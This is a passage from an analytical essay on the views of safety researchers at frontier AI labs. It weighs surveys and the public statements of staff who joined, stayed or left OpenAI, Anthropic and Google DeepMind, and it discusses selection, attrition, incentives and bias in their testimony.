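People who had left the labs could help separate these explanations, since anyone convinced by inside evidence should still agree with their former colleagues. The four former staff in the study had mixed views about how clear the path was, but four people are too few to settle the question. Field and colleagues also did not select participants for working on safety, and did not ask them whether a lab should be at the frontier.

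Other surveys suggest that concern depends on occupation as well as employer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports 111 responses to 1,090 invitations (10%). On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated was 1.6, compared with 3.3 among academics and 3.6 among people in industry. But only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those had taken part in the same fellowship. The survey also did not separate lab staff from people who worked elsewhere.

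Researchers who share a concern about AI can still disagree about the labs. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, found the field more divided than outsiders might think. When asked about the field's mistakes, some interviewees named its support for the leading AI companies, which they said had fuelled a race, and others named its calls for a pause. The interviewer did not sort the answers by employer, so the answers don't show whether lab staff were more likely to defend the companies.

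A newer survey covers what discourages people from raising concerns and how their employers handle those concerns. AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect employees in the AI industry, designed it with Coventry University for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Respondents need not name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare companies. That should make people more candid, but nobody will be able to use the answers to explain why staff at one lab agree with their employer more than staff at another.

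No public panel study of safety staff at any frontier lab appears to exist, but the named signers of "Pacing the Frontier" offer a partial substitute. On the first day, 867 people gave their names and employers, so a researcher could check a year later how many still work at the same lab and compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign. The researcher needs that comparison because some signers would leave even if their worries had nothing to do with it. At the rate SignalFire found for OpenAI's recruits, about 16 of the company's 330 first-day signers would do so within three months. Only four signers are publicly known to have resigned over safety or lost their jobs in a dispute about it.

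## What insiders say about joining, changing their minds and leaving

Surveys and signatures record what people think at one moment. People who have worked at the labs can also describe why they joined, what changed their minds and what made their colleagues leave. But they can't say how typical they are, and they have reason to justify their own decisions.

### Who refuses to join and who gives up

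Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has described the attraction and attrition stages of Schneider's model in online discussions. He wrote that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI. He added that those who do join and care a lot often become very stressed, and leave largely for that reason.

Refusals of this kind don't appear in a record of departures. Their effect would be visible only if new recruits to OpenAI were less worried than safety researchers elsewhere.

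Leaving because of stress also differs from leaving over a disagreement. Someone might accept that OpenAI should be at the frontier but find it unbearable to work on something so dangerous. If they resign, the remaining staff are a little less worried about AI on average, but no more likely to support the company's strategy.

Gao thought that most people who left OpenAI over extinction risk had felt sidelined or unhappy and had chosen to go. The only dismissal he knew of that might count as punishment for acting on such fears was Leopold Aschenbrenner's, and he called the circumstances complicated. He doubted that Aschenbrenner was the only employee to have gone that far, which suggests that OpenAI did not usually respond by firing people. (His count does not include the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026.)

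Daniel Kokotajlo gave a similar account after he left. He told Goldman that nobody had coordinated the 2024 departures and that people were "individually giving up". He also said that OpenAI was increasingly marginalizing those who focused on AGI safety. A critic who has resigned and a researcher who has stayed have opposite reasons to distort the story, so it matters that both describe people being sidelined. But they may have heard about it from the same colleagues.

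Someone replied to Gao that a company can filter out people with strong views on safety without firing any of them, if its reputation deters some from joining and it sidelines the rest. The managers' intent matters for judging them, but the effect on staff opinions is the same either way.

Gao also said that most employees have no strong beliefs about where their work is leading, and that they care about their pay, colleagues, families and whether the work is enjoyable. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and he thought such growth inevitably splits a company's culture because groups of recruits from Google or Amazon bring their old habits.

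The seven explanations of agreement set out earlier all assume that employees have an opinion, so they leave out indifference. Someone who has never thought hard about whether OpenAI should exist won't object to it, and an outsider could mistake the lack of objection for support. But Gao was describing employees in general, and safety staff have presumably thought about the danger more than most, since it is the reason for their jobs.

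A lab can also select for temperament. In OpenAI's *Joaquin at the Forum*, the company's head recruiter, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, says that people want to work with "like-minded people". He meant people who like jumping into the unknown and don't wait for permission, rather than people with a particular view of AI risk. A company that prefers such recruits may still end up with fewer cautious ones.

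Some people leave for reasons that have little to do with disagreement with their lab. In *Saying Goodbye*, mellogood, who worked with Anthropic's brand and web teams, praised the company's culture and blamed burnout for the decision to leave in mid-2026. After two years, mellogood had been there longer than 86.5% of the full-time staff, so less than a seventh of them could have changed their views over two years or more at Anthropic.

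### How colleagues and incentives change what seems reasonable

Kokotajlo warned that the people still at OpenAI risked groupthink. He told Goldman that majority opinion and incentives shape which views seem reasonable at a company. He was not surprised that AI companies concluded it would be good for humanity if they won the race to AGI, because their incentives favour that conclusion.

If he is right, departures can also change the minds of people who stay, much as in the second stage of Yudkowsky's evaporative cooling.

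Staff at several labs may each believe that their own employer should lead. At most one lab can be the most careful, so shared access to good evidence couldn't explain all of these beliefs. But attraction could explain the pattern as well as incentives could, because people apply to the lab they trust, whether that is OpenAI or Anthropic.

Shaya Zarkesh gives a more detailed account of how incentives might work at Anthropic. Zarkesh joined in October 2024 to research how to train AI to use computers, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and left around the end of August 2026. These were not safety jobs, but the letter is about the argument that many safety staff accept.

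In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying it can't trust its rivals to lead. This gives its staff a reason to think badly of those rivals, especially OpenAI, because a more charitable view would make their own work harder to defend on safety grounds.

According to Zarkesh, this is especially hard for people who think of themselves as altruists, because they may have to accept that work they are proud of has made the world worse. Zarkesh believes Anthropic selects for altruistic employees. If so, its hiring may make staff more prone to this bias, although altruism also gives them a reason to look for their own mistakes.

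Zarkesh resigned partly because of doubts, but recognized the extent of this "motivated reasoning" only afterwards, during three months that included hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. Socialization is one possible explanation, since views acquired from colleagues may fade once someone stops seeing those colleagues every day.

However, hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic could also have socialized Zarkesh into the opinions of its rivals and critics. Some of the change may have come from evidence too, because Zarkesh had noticed that Anthropic's competitors were coming to share many of its concerns about AI. One letter can't show how much each contributed.

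A panel study could test the claim about rivals by asking Anthropic's recruits how much they trust OpenAI. If Zarkesh is right, their trust should fall while they work at Anthropic and recover after they leave, unless OpenAI's behaviour changes.

Like Zarkesh, Mrinank Sharma said he had seen both himself and his colleagues struggle to live up to their values, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*.

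### Worried people who stay

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His agreement suggests that departures have not left only contented people at the company.

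Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the rest of Hubinger's reply. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, responded in a personal capacity that developers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them. He said the plan, as far as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment research to align their successors better than people can align current systems. He also said that many people at AI companies "desperately want to slow down". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that researchers at OpenAI also supported Coxon's warning.

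Fears of this size also exist outside the labs. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Hubinger is probably more worried than the respondents were, since his estimate covers only ten years, but he could easily have held this view before joining Anthropic.

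Marks also wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This seems to contradict attrition, because if worried people were more likely to leave, those who stayed long enough to reach senior jobs should be less worried than recent recruits. But even with attrition, the pattern could arise if earlier recruits were much more worried than later ones.

Suppose 80 of a lab's first 100 employees are very worried about AI. Half of those 80 leave, and everyone else stays. Of the 60 who remain, 40 (67%) are very worried. If 40% of later recruits are very worried, the veterans are still the more worried group, despite those departures.

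The pattern could have other causes. Senior staff may see more of the unreleased models and worry because of what they see. Companies may promote people who think carefully about risk, or junior employees may share the fear but feel less free to say so. Seniority is also different from length of service, and Marks was giving his impression, not survey results.

According to Coxon, many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. Axios talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly worried. Public statements may therefore have made lab staff look less worried about danger than they were.

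This evidence doesn't show that senior staff doubt their lab's strategy. They helped choose it, and anyone who thought the danger made it indefensible had a strong reason to leave before reaching a senior position. Departures could therefore have left a group of senior staff who are more supportive of building frontier AI but still very frightened of it.

### The case for staying

Marks wrote that AI developers continue despite the risk because they have commercial incentives and believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely. Someone can have that hope without thinking the company should be building frontier AI.

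The fullest explanation is *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote just before he started at Anthropic. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, where he led a team studying the risks of AI, and was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

He expected to be much more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee. He thought AI of the kind Anthropic builds had a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also believed no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try.

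He joined for these reasons:

- **Anthropic's effect:** Carlsmith thought that the good a frontier lab can do, for instance by publishing evidence of danger, probably outweighed the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be.
- **His own effect:** He thought one person's work could do good even at a company that does harm overall. He knew people in that position at other institutions, and thought they were right to be there.
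- **Rivals:** In his view, the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will build it anyway. Some competitors intend to continue whatever others do, so Anthropic could not stop them by setting an example.

The case for joining Anthropic depends heavily on what the company will do when safety is expensive. Carlsmith was wary of arguments that relied on it accepting crippling commercial losses. He thought a time might come when it should drop out of the AI race even if its competitors didn't, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

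In an online discussion, another Anthropic employee, who works on making models more capable, acknowledged a weakness in the argument about rivals. This person supported a global moratorium and would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt the same, but did not believe that they did. If people at several labs reason like this, all of them could stay because each underestimates the support at other labs. Open letters could help by showing how many people there agree, provided the letters cover strategy as well as danger.

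Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended trying to influence a company from inside. He argued that a large company is not a single coherent actor, so someone who can't change its media policy may still persuade its engineers to use safer methods or help its leaders make a critical decision well. He thought safety researchers could lose this influence by making public criticisms, because senior managers might come to see them as troublemakers. He also disagreed that a ban on superintelligence was politically achievable, so he was not simply hiding support for one.

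A critic replied that by staying, alignment researchers help make the race look acceptable, and that a mass resignation would alarm politicians. Nanda doubted this, because companies could present much of their ordinary training work as alignment research and keep going.

Zarkesh, who left, offers some support for the case for influence. In the letter, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents for transparency, bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next major training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Although Zarkesh doesn't say whether safety staff brought about these changes, they are the kind that people like Carlsmith hoped to encourage.

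The table compares four people who joined or stayed at a lab with two who left, using their own public statements.

| Person | Danger | Lab strategy | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, at OpenAI | Superintelligence could kill everyone | Racing to build it now "seems really bad" | Nobody yet knows how to make it safe |
| Kokotajlo, left OpenAI | The race to AGI is reckless | Labs want to win because their incentives favour it | OpenAI is not ready for AGI |
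| Hubinger, at Anthropic | More than 10% chance of extinction in a decade | Anthropic is trying its best | No plan yet for superintelligence |
| Marks, at Anthropic | Extinction possible within a few years | Companies continue because of money and fear of rivals | Current methods can't robustly align AI |
| Carlsmith, joined Anthropic | Double-digit chance of losing humanity's future | Anthropic probably does more good than harm | No company has an adequate plan |
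| Zarkesh, left Anthropic | Slowing down for safety is an extremely high-stakes problem | Anthropic's overall effect is hard to justify | Competition has weakened safety policies |

Almost everyone in the table doubts that current safeguards would be enough for much more powerful systems, and the two who left are not clearly more worried about AI than the other four. The clearest disagreement is between Carlsmith and Zarkesh, over strategy. But even views on strategy don't neatly separate those who left from those who stayed, since Gao wishes the labs could agree not to race and has stayed at OpenAI.

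### Biases of leavers, stayers and the silent

People who have resigned have a reason to make the lab sound worse than it was, because that helps justify their decision. Those who stay have a reason to exaggerate their influence or the recklessness of rivals. Testimony is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices or Hubinger says the company has no plan for superintelligence. Kokotajlo likewise told Goldman that he did not regret joining OpenAI, saying he had learned useful things and probably made a positive difference there.

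Critics of the labs would not accept Hubinger's warning as testimony against his interest. Axios reports that they accuse the companies of exaggerating how powerful AI is in order to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. An extinction warning could serve those purposes, but an admission that the company can't yet control superintelligence is harder to explain that way.

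Money may also affect what stayers believe. Carlsmith decided to accept equity for now, partly because of what he could donate and partly for his own security and freedom, although he recognized that it could bias decisions about safety. Another Anthropic employee replied that equity had almost no effect on their own judgement compared with their social environment, a prestigious job and the appeal of being an insider. A reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them.

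Carlsmith's essay is especially useful because he published his views before he started work at Anthropic. If he later becomes more confident in the company, anyone can compare his new opinion with the old one, as in a panel study. He showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, so it was not entirely independent of the company. He also wrote that he might change his mind for good reasons, so a change would not prove that his colleagues had socialized him.

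Employees also vary in how freely they can speak. Carlsmith needed Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there. Nanda said company communications departments often require the right to edit podcasts, and advised audiences to assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a "vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly, even when he hardly cared whether he kept his job at OpenAI. In hindsight, he often couldn't identify anything specific he should have been afraid of.

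The people in the table are also unusual because they have strong opinions and like to write about them. Nanda pointed out that most safety staff have no public profile. Many may have stayed because they like the work, or left for more money at another company, and never written publicly about it. Journalists and readers hear far more from people like Zarkesh and Hubinger, so testimony probably exaggerates how much leavers and stayers think about their lab's strategy.
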